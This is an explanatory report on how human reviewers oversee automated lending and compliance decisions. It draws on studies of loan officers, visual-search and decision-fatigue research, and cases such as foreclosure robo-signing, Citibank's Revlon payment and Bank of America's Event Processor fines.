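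A companion experiment, *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), deals with that second kind of error. People and an algorithm again evaluated loan applications together. The researchers varied whether the evaluators saw the full information and whether they saw the algorithm's full rationale. They did not test encouraging loan officers to push back, although news coverage has presented the experiment that way. The joint decisions were better than those of people alone and of the algorithm alone.

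Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from a small number of well-chosen corrections. Overriding it too often made decisions worse. Evaluators did best when they overrode the algorithm because its reasoning was inconsistent. An explanation might, for instance, give a long, clean repayment record as the main reason for refusing someone. Seeing the explanations hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it helped them choose better when to disagree. They refused fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly more who later defaulted.

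The break-even condition predicts this. A lender gains little from telling its reviewers to be more sceptical, because they will change more right decisions along with the wrong ones. It gains more by giving them something that helps them tell the two apart. Similarly, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, whereas information about the patient's context did.

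### What loan officers add in small-business lending

In small-business lending, much of the useful information never appears in a data field. A lender may need to know whether a borrower's daughters would help with repayments, or why his company is being sued. Economists call this soft information. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines its value at a lending company in China's Zhejiang province.

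Loan officers made the company's decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them without human involvement from 2021 to mid-2023. Then the company brought officers back. A new cap on interest rates, 24% in its case, prevented it from charging the riskiest borrowers enough to cover the risk. Competition was also pushing it to lend to a wider range of small businesses, for which soft information presumably mattered more.

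Now the AI uses over 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application, then makes the final decision and must record the reasons and anything new from the meeting. This review is far more thorough than most automated lending allows. At 30 minutes each, the invented lender's 600 hours would cover 1,200 files.

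Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. They estimated that the loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan each on the officers' terms and would have earned 12,109 yuan on the AI's. The average gain was only 0.2% of the amount lent, and the officers lowered the profit on about 43% of the loans.

Even that average is somewhat uncertain, because nobody observed what the AI's terms would have earned. The officers typically lent more, for longer and at a lower rate than the AI recommended, so the researchers had to assume that borrowers would have been just as likely to default on the AI's terms. The AI had recommended refusing about 61% of the loans, and for these the researchers assumed that the company would have lent the money to other people at its average rate. Their conclusions about when officers do well, which come from comparisons between loans, are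 more reliable than the average because they held when the researchers changed the assumptions about interest rates, loan amounts and default risk.

The table converts their estimates into percentage points of the amount lent. Each figure compares loans with the stated feature to the other loans.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in what the officer added |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +0.46 |
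| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flows | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| An existing client or acquaintance had referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Officer discussed the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +0.22 |
| Officer asked for data that the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Application came through staff in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 |
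| Officer was behind colleagues in the number of approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same home town | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Borrower had loans from other institutions | 38.3% | −1.47 |

Every form of soft information that the researchers measured helped. Notes about family support were associated with an extra gain more than twice the average. Officers did worst on complicated cases where the relevant facts were already in the data, such as when a borrower owed money to several institutions. Chen and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, since the company's dashboard marks such loans and the officers should know that the AI handles them well. One officer told them that people with more than ten years' experience have better judgement than the model. It's also possible that these cases are hard and that officers overestimate how much they can learn about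 someone's debts in half an hour of conversation.

Chen and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) on trade credit, where a supplier lets a customer pay later. All the lenders received recommendations from an automated system, and half got more freedom to depart from those recommendations. Credit risk fell more when lenders had this freedom, especially for private clients without social media accounts, about whom an outside system may well have the least information.

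### Pay, authority and fear of blame

An officer with excellent information may still use it badly if she has a reason to. At the Zhejiang company, the number of approvals was an important target, and a large screen in the meeting room showed everyone's progress in real time. Officers who had fallen behind made worse changes to the AI's recommendations.

On 1 July 2024 the company began evaluating officers with equal weight on the number of loans they approved and the default rate of their loans over the previous 12 months. Afterwards, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains than before, and home-town ties and remote applications with smaller losses. But officers who lagged behind their colleagues lost more value, as did those who showed signs of algorithm aversion. Perhaps being personally answerable for defaults makes people more reluctant to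 rely on a machine. It is unclear how much of the change was due to pay, because the new rules applied to everyone at once and the company separated its loan approval department from sales at about the same time.

Bonuses can also affect what a reviewer wants to know. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. When an explanation revealed that the AI had penalised female or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they sought out the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations appeared purely financial, which suggests that participants did not want to find evidence of discrimination. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when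 these would have made their decisions more accurate. A lender that wants its reviewers to read explanations should therefore include them in the file by default.

Züger and colleagues identified similar conditions in German consumer lending, through a roundtable with 13 experts and interviews with 19 people from banks, regulators, advice services and elsewhere. Their study shows what experienced people believe is important, not how it affects decisions, but some of it is hard to dispute. A risk analyst needs enough freedom to reassess the application independently, though Züger and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee better decisions. She also needs to understand what kind of system she is reviewing. Front-line staff often spoke of their bank's "AI", while managers explained that it was a set of fixed rules. An analyst who believes the system has learned from thousands of past borrowers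 may assume that some of them were living on severance pay. If she knows that it only applies written rules, she can ask whether any of them covers this case.

The bank's attitude to mistakes also affects how analysts review recommendations. According to Züger and colleagues, reviewers who fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision may examine it for longer but be less willing to depart from the recommendation. A bank can unintentionally make this worse if it investigates every default on a loan that an analyst approved against the software's advice but never looks at the good customers she refused. She will soon learn to avoid approving loans that the software advises against.

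Some institutions also let staff act on a feeling. A financial researcher told Züger and colleagues about a lender that will reject even a consumer loan if the employee has a bad feeling about it, although everything in the file looks good. The employee may sometimes have noticed a real problem, but a colleague can't check a feeling, and the lender can't use repayments to find out whether it was right because the applicant never got the loan.

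## What high volume does to individual review

The analyst who found the severance agreement was reading one file carefully, but each of the invented lender's four reviewers can read 1,500 files a month, or about 70 a working day. If those files are typical of all the lender's decisions, 2% of them are wrong, so a reviewer sees one or two errors a day and none on about half of her mornings. Her thousandth file is no harder than her first, but by then she knows that a careful search rarely finds an error, her attention has had hours to wander, and she remembers what she decided about the last few applicants. She may also be tired. Researchers have studied these influences separately, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

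### People miss more errors when errors are rare

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in simulated baggage scans. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, their main result was that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the scans contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

The usual explanation is that people stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, they inspect less of the image before deciding it contains no target, so they answer faster and miss more. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* says that in some circumstances people may also get used to answering "absent" and do so too early. A reviewer who clicks "confirm" on 49 files out of 50 could fall into either habit. An "are you sure?" prompt might let her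 take back a hasty click, but it won't help her catch an error in a payslip she never opened.

Training doesn't seem to prevent this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect stubborn and cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer raised detection. This remedy also made people report more targets that weren't there.

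For a lender, that side effect could cancel the benefit. At a 2% error rate, catching another 10% of the errors would not reduce the total number of errors if reviewers also wrongly overrode another 0.2% of all decisions.

Unexpected kinds of errors may be especially easy to miss. In an experiment from *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and, at the same time, for anything in certain broader categories. When the category targets were rare, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific objects. A reviewer whose checklist mentions income and address might similarly notice an incorrect income but overlook an employer that doesn't exist.

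### Attention over a long watch

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in a shift. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in equal steps and respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three.

A loan file stays on the screen, unlike a double jump, which is over in a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between experiments with brief signals and medical screening, where the expert can study an image until she chooses to move on. A reviewer whose attention lapses can therefore reread the page if she notices the lapse.

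A reviewer may not notice a rare error. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute the missed rare targets mainly to mind wandering. If they are right, that would help explain why forcing people to answer more slowly didn't work, since a bored person can sit through a delay without paying attention.

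### From pictures to loan files

The 7% and 30% from the baggage experiment are not reliable figures for a lender's budget. Searching a picture takes a few seconds, and any target is visible in it. An error in a loan file may not be visible in any single place, because it may be a conflict between a payslip and an income field, or a document that is missing because nobody asked for it. The reviewer usually also sees a recommendation, which adds the risk of automation bias. But she can avoid an open-ended search by comparing the same fields with the same documents in every file.

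The situation that seems to produce the effect does carry over to loan review. The reviewer decides when she has read enough, and stopping early is almost always fine. If she misses an error, she will probably never hear about it. Reviewers of loan files therefore probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but the lender has to measure its own reviewers to learn how much larger. The effect should be weaker among the invented lender's flagged cases, where 24% of decisions are wrong.

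### The influence of the previous case

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that asylum judges, loan reviewers and baseball umpires tended to alternate their decisions for reasons unrelated to the merits of the cases. A loan reviewer might therefore be more likely to approve an applicant after refusing three loans in a row than to approve one with identical finances after approving three. A summary published by PBS describes the bias as slight.

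The three economists think people underestimate how often streaks occur by chance, so after three approvals, a fourth begins to feel careless. They can't completely rule out a contrast effect, in which a decent application looks weak because the previous one was excellent. Quotas and a wish to treat all parties fairly explain the data less well. The tendency was stronger after longer streaks, among less experienced people, when successive cases were similar or close together in time, and when incentives to be accurate were weaker. A review queue can easily meet all of these conditions.

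In someone reviewing software's recommendations, this bias would work against the rare-target effect. Streaks of 50 correct recommendations are normal at a 2% error rate, so a reviewer who distrusts streaks might start to change correct decisions. The people in these three settings made their own decisions rather than confirming a computer's, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger. A lender that assigns files in random order can check by comparing how often its reviewers override a recommendation right after an override with how often they do so right after a confirmation.

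### Approval rates over the working day

*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) examined 26,501 decisions that 30 credit officers at a large bank made in March 2016 on requests from corporate borrowers for easier repayment terms. The bank's software decided about 65,000 straightforward requests on its own and left the harder ones to the officers. Each officer decided 46 a day on average, and sometimes as many as 134.

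The officers approved about 40% of the requests, so refusal was the default. Baer and Schnall controlled for the loan's size, rating and other recorded features, and found that the chance of approval fell in the late morning, recovered in the afternoon and fell again after 17:00.

| Time of the decision | Estimated chance of approval for a typical request |
|---|---|
| Before 11:00 | 36.3% |
| 11:00–11:59 | 33.2% |
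| 12:00–12:59 | 32.3% |
| 13:00–13:59 | 32.1% |
| 14:00–14:59 | 34.0% |
| 15:00–15:59 | 36.5% |
| 16:00–16:59 | 35.5% |
| 17:00 or later | 32.5% |

Refusal can be riskier than it looks, because a customer who can't meet the old terms may stop paying altogether. Baer and Schnall estimate that if the officers had judged every request as they did before 11:00, they would have approved 569 more, customers would have repaid 32 more loans, and the bank would have collected an extra $509,023 that month. This assumes that approval itself caused the better repayment. The officers may also have approved requests because they saw promising details that the bank's database didn't record, in which case the true loss would be lower.

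Fatigue isn't the only possible explanation. The bank's log recorded when an officer registered a decision, but not when she took a break or did other work, so Baer and Schnall couldn't link the afternoon recovery to rest. Harder cases at midday are a less likely explanation, because the bank's workflow system, not the officers, set the order, and customers whose cases came up around midday were no less likely to repay. The pattern also remained when the analysis allowed for the time spent on each case, which makes it less likely that officers postponed approvals until after lunch because they took longer than refusals (12.9 minutes compared with 11.2).

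Both objections come from a dispute over a study of parole judges, which found that they granted parole less often the longer they had gone without a break. Critics replied that the judges might have ordered their cases by difficulty, and a simulation showed that the effect could be partly an artefact if favourable rulings take longer than refusals.

The theory behind much of this research has held up less well. Psychologists call it ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs down with use. In a project that Martin Hagger and colleagues published in 2016, 23 laboratories repeated one of the theory's experiments with over 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. Baer and Schnall suggest that depletion may appear only after many hours of demanding work, which a short laboratory task can't reproduce. They may be right, but a lender doesn't need to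 know the cause. If approval rates change with the time of day but the mix of applicants doesn't, some applicants are getting worse decisions.

Some studies measure workload by the number of decisions instead of hours. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 386,924 forecasts by financial analysts, whose accuracy fell as they issued more forecasts in a day. Tired analysts also relied more on rules of thumb, such as following other analysts.

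### Foreclosure affidavits that nobody read

An organisation can make the effects of high volume much worse. In many US states a lender needs a court's approval to foreclose on a home. An employee typically swears in an affidavit that the lender owns or holds the mortgage and that the borrower is behind on payments. The court often decides from the documents, without a trial. The affidavit is a form of individual review because the signer is supposed to have personal knowledge of that borrower's case.

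After 2007, foreclosures rose faster than the number of staff handling them. *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), by the US housing department's Office of Inspector General (HUD OIG), reports that the bank's employees signed about 4,000 foreclosure documents in November 2009 and more than 64,000 in April 2010. One manager looked for her name on each document and signed it. She estimated that she signed 100 in half an hour or less, which is at most 18 seconds each, less than the 21.6 seconds the invented lender would have for each decision.

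Another manager testified that she spent two to three minutes on each document and up to two hours a day signing. The bank's log records 8,884 signatures from her in July 2010. Even if she had signed for two hours on each of that month's 21 working days, she would have averaged 17 seconds per signature.

The signers generally believed that someone else had verified the facts. A vice president told one manager this and said she only had to find the "sign here" sticker. Employees in India checked the amounts owed, but their American colleagues could not explain to investigators how. Quality control staff mainly checked that the name and title stamps were straight and legible. The bank measured speed more carefully, with a standard of 49 affidavits an hour in its performance reviews. When the backlog reached thousands of documents, a notary and her colleagues complained about the deadlines.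 Managers told them to carry on and to stop checking the details.

Other companies behaved similarly. An Ally employee claimed to have signed as many as 400 documents a day, according to Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit*. National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans* reports that instead of correcting a problem, Wells Fargo cut its deadline for processing documents from 5–7 days to 24–48 hours.

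Most of these foreclosures apparently weren't mistaken. Federal regulators examined about 2,800 files from 14 companies for the *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their loans. A small number of foreclosures should still have stopped, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy, had legal protection as a member of the armed forces or was already on a trial plan with easier terms. Some affidavits also misstated the debt, usually by less than $500 and nearly half the time to the borrower's disadvantage. The courts needed someone to read the file for cases like these. The regulators couldn't estimate how common such cases were, partly because they had chosen the files by complaints, location and judgement rather than at random.

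### Three approvals at Citibank

Citibank administered a loan from a group of lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon. In August 2020 it meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders, but it sent them nearly $900 million, almost all of it Citibank's own money, and so paid off the loan three years early. Three people had approved the payment. Judge Jesse Furman reconstructed how this happened in his February 2021 judgment.

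For this transaction, staff had to enter the payment in Citibank's software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then redirect the principal to an internal account. Redirecting it meant changing three fields, but the contractor who entered the payment changed only one. A second contractor checked the entry, and a senior manager at Citibank gave the final approval, noting that the principal was going to the internal account. All three wrongly believed that changing one field was enough. The software showed a warning that money was about to leave the bank, but it didn't include the amount, and they expected some money to leave because the interest was supposed to.

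Some lenders returned the money and others kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could keep it, but Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that his decision did not stand. Volume and fatigue are poor explanations for this error, because it was a single, unusual payment and the people who approved it seem to have looked at the field they thought mattered.

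### Why a second approver may add little

A second reviewer greatly reduces the number of missed errors if the two reviewers' misses are unrelated. If each misses 30% of errors, both will miss only 9%. At Citibank the misses were closely related because all three people saw the same entry and had the same false belief about it, and a fourth person with that belief would have approved the payment too.

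Suppose that half of the errors a reviewer misses are ones nobody could detect from her screen. A colleague with the same screen can't catch those either. Even if the two work independently, together they will miss about 18% of errors, twice the figure from the simple calculation.

Two reviewers may also not work independently. The first may read less closely because she knows someone will check her work, and the second because she sees her colleague's signature. If the first reviewer now misses 50% of errors and the second catches only a fifth of those, the pair misses 40%. The lender would have done better with one reviewer who thought she was alone. In visual search experiments by Wolfe's group, having two people search together was one of the remedies that failed, which gives this worry some support.

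A second approver is more useful if she has different evidence. Someone at Citibank who knew only that about $7.8 million should leave the bank, and who saw the total about to leave, could have stopped the payment without knowing about the three fields. Software can also compare the two amounts, probably more reliably. For a loan, the second person can redo the decision, but this takes more work than a second click, so a lender can do it for fewer cases.

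### Signs that review has become a signature

A manager can look for four signs in the review log. None of them proves that reviewers have stopped reading.

A reviewer who confirms 100 loan files in half an hour can't have read them in that time, but she may have read them earlier and recorded her decisions together. In Baer and Schnall's data, the time between one officer's successive decisions ranged from 0 to 359 minutes. A gap of 0 minutes doesn't show that an officer decided without thinking. Long gaps are also weak evidence of care, since a file can stay open while the reviewer is at lunch, and the officer with the 359-minute gap surely didn't think about one request for six hours.

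A very low override rate is more suspicious the more files a reviewer has seen. At a 2% error rate, 36% of batches of 50 files contain no errors, so a reviewer who changed nothing in one batch may have done her job perfectly. Among 1,000 typical files there should be about 20 errors, and a reviewer who changed nothing has almost certainly missed some or lacked the authority to act, unless she sent faulty files back for correction, which the log might not count as an override. Setting a minimum override rate would be a bad response, because reviewers could reach it by changing decisions that were right.

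**Identical comments.** Signers of the Bank of America affidavits claimed personal knowledge that they didn't have. But reviewers can honestly repeat the same comment across many files. If 300 applicants sent payslips that match their stated income, "payslip matches stated income" is a good comment on all 300, and many lenders want standard wording so that they can count reasons. The comment is strong evidence of a careless review when it doesn't fit the file, for instance because the applicant is self-employed and never sent a payslip.

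**Approvals that speed up as the backlog grows.** This is perhaps the most worrying sign, because it can mean that reviewers are reading each file less carefully. Sometimes the extra files are easier to review. The Bank of America notary who complained about deadlines said that half of the documents in her backlog were duplicates. A lender may also have hired faster readers or bought a tool that puts the relevant documents side by side. To check whether reviewers miss more when they are busy, the lender can have someone redo a random selection of decisions from the busiest days and from quiet ones, and compare how many errors the reviewers missed.

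## Choosing which cases are flagged

If a lender's reviewers can't read every file carefully, it can send them fewer, but the flagging rule then determines which errors they can catch. The invented lender's software flags 1,200 of the 2,000 wrong decisions. Even perfect reviewers would miss the other 800 because they would never see them.

### How a flagging rule is built

To build a rule, the lender picks something that its software can measure before the decision takes effect, such as the size of the loan or the gap between the stated income and the payslip. It then sets a threshold and flags the cases above it. If it has several rules, it must also decide how to combine them. Flagging a case whenever any one rule applies is simple but produces a long queue. The lender can instead give each warning sign points and flag the case when the total is high enough. This shortens the queue, but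 a single serious sign may not score enough points to flag the case.

| Kind of flag | A possible rule at the lender | Errors that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Stated income is more than 20% above the payslip | Errors nobody anticipated, and people who know the limit and stay within it |
| Risk score | Warning signs add up to 60 points or more | Cases with one serious sign that earns few points |
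| Low model confidence | The model is less than 90% sure of its decision | Errors about which the model is sure |
| Unusual input | The application looks very different from past ones | False information that looks ordinary |
| Missing document | The file contains no payslip | Forged documents, and documents nobody thought to request |
| High value | The loan is above €50,000 | Errors in small loans, and large sums that someone has split up |

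Flagging low-confidence cases makes sense because a model is usually wrong more often when its confidence is low. But its confidence depends on the data it receives, so this rule can miss errors caused by false or incomplete data. The man with the severance agreement had an income of zero in his bank's system. A model trained on past borrowers would predict with almost complete confidence that someone with no income can't repay, so the rule wouldn't flag the refusal. A forged payslip can lead to a wrongful approval in the same way. If it shows €6,000 a month, the model may predict with 98% confidence that a small loan is safe, and the lender will pay out without a review.

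Errors in high-confidence decisions also add up. Suppose the invented lender flags only the 5,000 decisions with the lowest confidence scores from its model, and the scores for the other 95,000 average 99.16%. If those scores are accurate, about 800 of the unflagged decisions (0.84%) are still wrong. If the scores are too high, the number of errors is larger.

Fixed rules are easy to explain and therefore easy to evade. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) describes two of the bank's customers, both in the online car auction business, who received more than 680,000 money orders between October 2020 and May 2025. Groups of orders often had consecutive numbers and added up to just under $3,000, the amount at which a buyer has to show identification. A rule that flagged only large deposits would have missed nearly all of these orders, although the suspicious groups totaled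 over $660 million.

Sometimes the rules don't cover a type of transaction, or someone has switched them off for certain customers. FinCEN, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, found that UBS Financial Services had failed to properly monitor more than 50,000 foreign-currency wires, worth over $10 billion in total, after assuring the agency that it would soon fix its automated system. *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) reports that certain exempt customers at Bank of America scored zero for signs of structuring (splitting cash transactions to stay below a reporting limit), regardless of what transactions they made.

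A rule that flags unusual inputs can miss an error that has become common. If the software misreads every payslip from one large employer, the misread files soon look normal. The rule also flags honest people whose circumstances are merely rare, such as someone living on severance pay. Flagging them may still be worthwhile, since the software has the least data on cases like theirs, but the lender can expect many false alarms.

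Even all six kinds of flag together can miss a case. An applicant might ask to borrow €8,000 and submit a complete file with a good forgery of an average payslip. She breaks no rule and looks like thousands of other borrowers, and the model predicts with high confidence that she will repay. All six flags rely on what is in the file, and nothing in hers looks wrong, so someone would have to phone the employer to discover the forgery.

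### How a tighter threshold improves the dashboard

Suppose a lender gives each decision a risk score from 0 to 100 and flags those that score 60 or more. A manager who is tired of false alarms raises the threshold to 70, which halves the review queue.

| | Threshold of 60 | Threshold of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged decisions | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Wrong decisions among them | 1,200 | 900 |
| Share of flags that are useful | 24% | 36% |
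| False alarms | 3,800 | 1,600 |
| Time to read them all | 500 hours | 250 hours |
| Wrong decisions left unflagged | 800 | 1,100 |

The manager's dashboard probably shows the share of useful flags, the false alarms and the hours, all of which have improved. It can't show the share of errors missed (the last row), because nobody has checked the unflagged decisions. The lender now fails to flag 55% of its errors, up from 40%, so reviewers never see them.

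Almost any score that works at all will produce this pattern. Errors are more common among high scores than low ones, so cutting off the lower end of the queue raises the error rate among the cases that remain. If the lender flagged only its ten most suspicious decisions and nine were wrong, 90% of its flags would be useful, but 1,991 errors would go unflagged. The lender therefore learns little about a threshold from the share of useful flags unless it also estimates how many errors lie below the threshold.

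A shorter queue could still be better if it made the reviewers more careful. Suppose they catch 60% of the errors in the long queue, or 720 a month. To correct as many in the short queue, they would have to catch 80% of its errors, which is a large improvement to expect from extra time alone. If they already caught more than 75% in the long queue, even catching every error in the short one would correct fewer.

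The break-even condition for individual review gives a reason to limit flagging that doesn't depend on staff numbers. Of the 2,500 decisions that the manager removed from the queue, 300 (12%) are wrong. If missing an error and overriding a correct decision are equally harmful, reviewers improve such a group when they are more than 7.3 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. A team that catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 3% of correct decisions is 20 times as likely, so it would fix 180 of these decisions and spoil 66. The same team would do more harm than good in a group where fewer than about 5% of decisions are wrong. Its threshold should therefore be lower than 70, but below some point more flags would make the lender's decisions worse.

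### Sampling below the threshold

A manager can find out what a new threshold misses by taking a below-threshold sample, a random selection of cases that scored too low to be flagged. A reviewer then examines each case as thoroughly as a flagged one. She shouldn't know its score, because a low score may lead her to expect nothing and stop reading early. The safest method is therefore re-performance, in which she works through the case independently without seeing the system's result.

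The number of errors in the sample depends heavily on which scores the cases come from. If the lender draws 200 cases from all 97,500 unflagged decisions, it should expect about two errors, and the manager may conclude that the threshold is fine. If it draws 200 from the 2,500 that scored between 60 and 69, it should expect about 24. Both results are correct, but only the second shows what the lender would gain by moving the threshold back. Re-performing 200 cases takes 50 hours, a fifth of the time the shorter queue has freed.

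Before drawing the sample, the lender should decide what error rate would make it lower the threshold. For the team above, this limit has to be somewhat higher than 5%, since the reviewers' time costs money. An estimate of 12% is well above that, even allowing for a margin of error, so the threshold should go back to 60. The lender then samples the scores from 50 to 59 and lowers the threshold again if the error rate there is still above its limit. If the lowest-scoring flagged cases contain almost no errors, it can instead raise the threshold and miss few errors.

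The choice of threshold depends on whether the next group of cases, with an error rate of 12%, is worth reading. At 6 minutes a file, the lender would need 50 minutes of reading for each error in this group, which seems worthwhile if the error is a wrongly refused loan. The error rate among flagged cases is three times as high, at 36%, but that doesn't show that the threshold is in the right place. The 36% average includes the highest scores, which the lender would review under any threshold.

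Sometimes the sample shows that the score itself needs changing. Suppose 18 of the 24 errors concern self-employed applicants, who make up a small part of the group. Lowering the threshold for everyone would add 2,500 files to the queue, while adding ten points to self-employed applicants' scores would catch most of the same errors with far fewer files. If cases below the threshold are decided wrongly more often than those above it, the score is ranking cases badly, and the lender should correct the weights before it adjusts the threshold.

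After correcting the 24 errors found in the sample, the lender has good reason to believe that about 276 more remain in the same month's group, but it doesn't know which decisions they are. It could review the whole group, which would take 250 hours. For a bank that must report suspicious transactions, ignoring such a result can be illegal.

### Bank of America's Event Processor

Bank of America had this kind of evidence for years. In June 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Merrill, the bank's broker, $7.5 million. In October, FinCEN fined the bank itself $1.2 billion, and the OCC imposed a record $750 million penalty that FinCEN credited against its own. The SEC and FinCEN cases both concerned a monitoring system called Event Processor.

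The SEC's *In the Matter of Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated* (2026) describes a system that collected alerts from automated monitoring and from employees who had noticed something suspicious, grouped related alerts and gave each group a risk score. Investigators received a group only if it scored at least 20 points. New alerts could raise a group's score, but if the group hadn't reached 20 points after 13 months, the system retired the alerts that had reached that age and formed a new group from the more recent ones.

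Suppose a customer triggers a 6-point alert every five months. After the third alert, he has 18 points. The first alert retires before the fourth arrives, so his total drops to 12 and then returns to 18. He can keep triggering alerts for years without anyone investigating him.

According to Legal 500, FinCEN's order attributes the figure of 20 to "stakeholder judgment" rather than data, and the bank kept it until December 2023. Internal tests repeatedly showed that the points were also wrong, with some high-risk factors earning only one. A customer who triggered only alerts of that kind would need 20 of them within 13 months before the system opened a case.

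Bank of America and Merrill regularly sampled groups below the threshold to estimate the SAR yield, the share of groups that would require a suspicious activity report if investigated. Legal 500 gives yields of 38% to 45% for groups just below 20 points, and the SEC says yields below the threshold were sometimes higher than those above it. The sampling showed that the threshold was excluding reportable activity, but the bank didn't act on the results.

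The OCC instead measured the share of suspicious activity captured by the system that the bank failed to investigate. According to Crowley and Priamursky, this share was between 18% and 44% from 2019 to 2023. The SAR yields fall in a similar range, but they measure how often groups just below the threshold were reportable.

In 2021 the bank lowered its risk weights on balance, which made it harder for a group to reach 20 points. Legal 500 reports that the bank described the change in terms of "case load reduction" and a "permissible" loss of suspicious activity reports.

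In 2023, another test drew attention to gaps in the bank's controls. The global head of financial crimes at the time told a senior manager to repeat it, and the second version concluded that Event Processor was "working as intended". A bank has good reason to repeat a test if the first sample was biased or an investigator applied the wrong standard, but it should correct the mistake first and keep both results. If managers repeat only the tests they dislike, a bad threshold is more likely to pass. For example, if a test has a one-in-five chance of passing a bad threshold by luck, repeating every failed test once and keeping the better result raises that chance to 36%, even if everyone who runs the test is honest.

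The bank lowered the threshold in December 2023 and reviewed groups that had fallen below the old one. It found nearly 8,900 SARs it should have filed, covering almost $4 billion in transactions. Merrill's share included large transfers in round amounts, cash transactions that looked like structuring, and activity by people who were already the subject of a SAR. A SAR reports a suspicion, so these figures don't show how much of the money came from crime. They also exclude anything still below the new threshold.

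The bank expected that lowering the threshold would double its investigations and estimated that it would need about 750 more people, according to Legal 500. ua.news' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* puts the increase at about 16,000 investigations a month, or 21 for each new employee, which is roughly one per working day. FinCEN concluded that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. That is plausible, since 750 people at an assumed $120,000 each would cost $90 million a year.

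Another warning sign, visible without any sampling, was that for several years more than a third of the bank's investigations began because of outside events such as subpoenas and police inquiries. Some of these are inevitable because the police know things that a bank doesn't, but a bank can check whether its system had already scored those customers and, if so, why it hadn't opened a case. Like appeals, these cases can't provide an error rate, but they can show which signs the system gives too few points.

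Legal 500 describes customers who claimed to work in logistics or electronics, paid off strangers' credit cards and wired money to China "for goods". Many of these transactions went through even after the bank had lowered the threshold. The Western Journal's *BoA Hit With Record Breaking Fine* (2026) quotes a CNN report on a similar flaw in the bank's separate sanctions filter, which didn't give high priority to transactions that matched both the name and the date of birth of someone on the sanctions list. Investigators might therefore receive such an alert but review it too late.

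### Whether sampling created the duty to report

US brokers must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a transaction involves certain kinds of illegal or unexplained activity. The SEC's case relied on the below-threshold samples. Their high yields gave Merrill reason to suspect that investigating certain groups would lead to SARs, but it didn't investigate them.

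One objection to this reasoning is that the duty to file concerns particular transactions, and a sample may show that 40% of a set of groups are reportable without identifying which ones. Another is that it might seem to punish a firm for testing, since a firm that never sampled would not have had the evidence. No court ruled on either objection, because Merrill settled without admitting the findings.

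The first part of the objection is somewhat persuasive, but it shows only that Merrill couldn't have filed the reports immediately. Merrill could have investigated the groups to find out which were reportable. The second part is weaker, because avoiding testing doesn't protect a bank. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) reports that the OCC also faulted the bank because its audit function had failed to identify long-standing problems. A firm that samples below its threshold should expect to have to act on what it finds.

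### When limited capacity justifies a threshold

Bank of America admitted that it had willfully violated the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. But it also said, in a statement quoted in KSAT's *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (2026), that it had invested billions of dollars in technology and dedicated thousands of employees to fighting financial crime. One could argue more generally that every institution has a limited number of investigators, so it has to set its thresholds according to how many cases they can review. A bank that flags twice as many cases as its staff can read will get a backlog or careless reviews, and either could be worse than flagging fewer cases.

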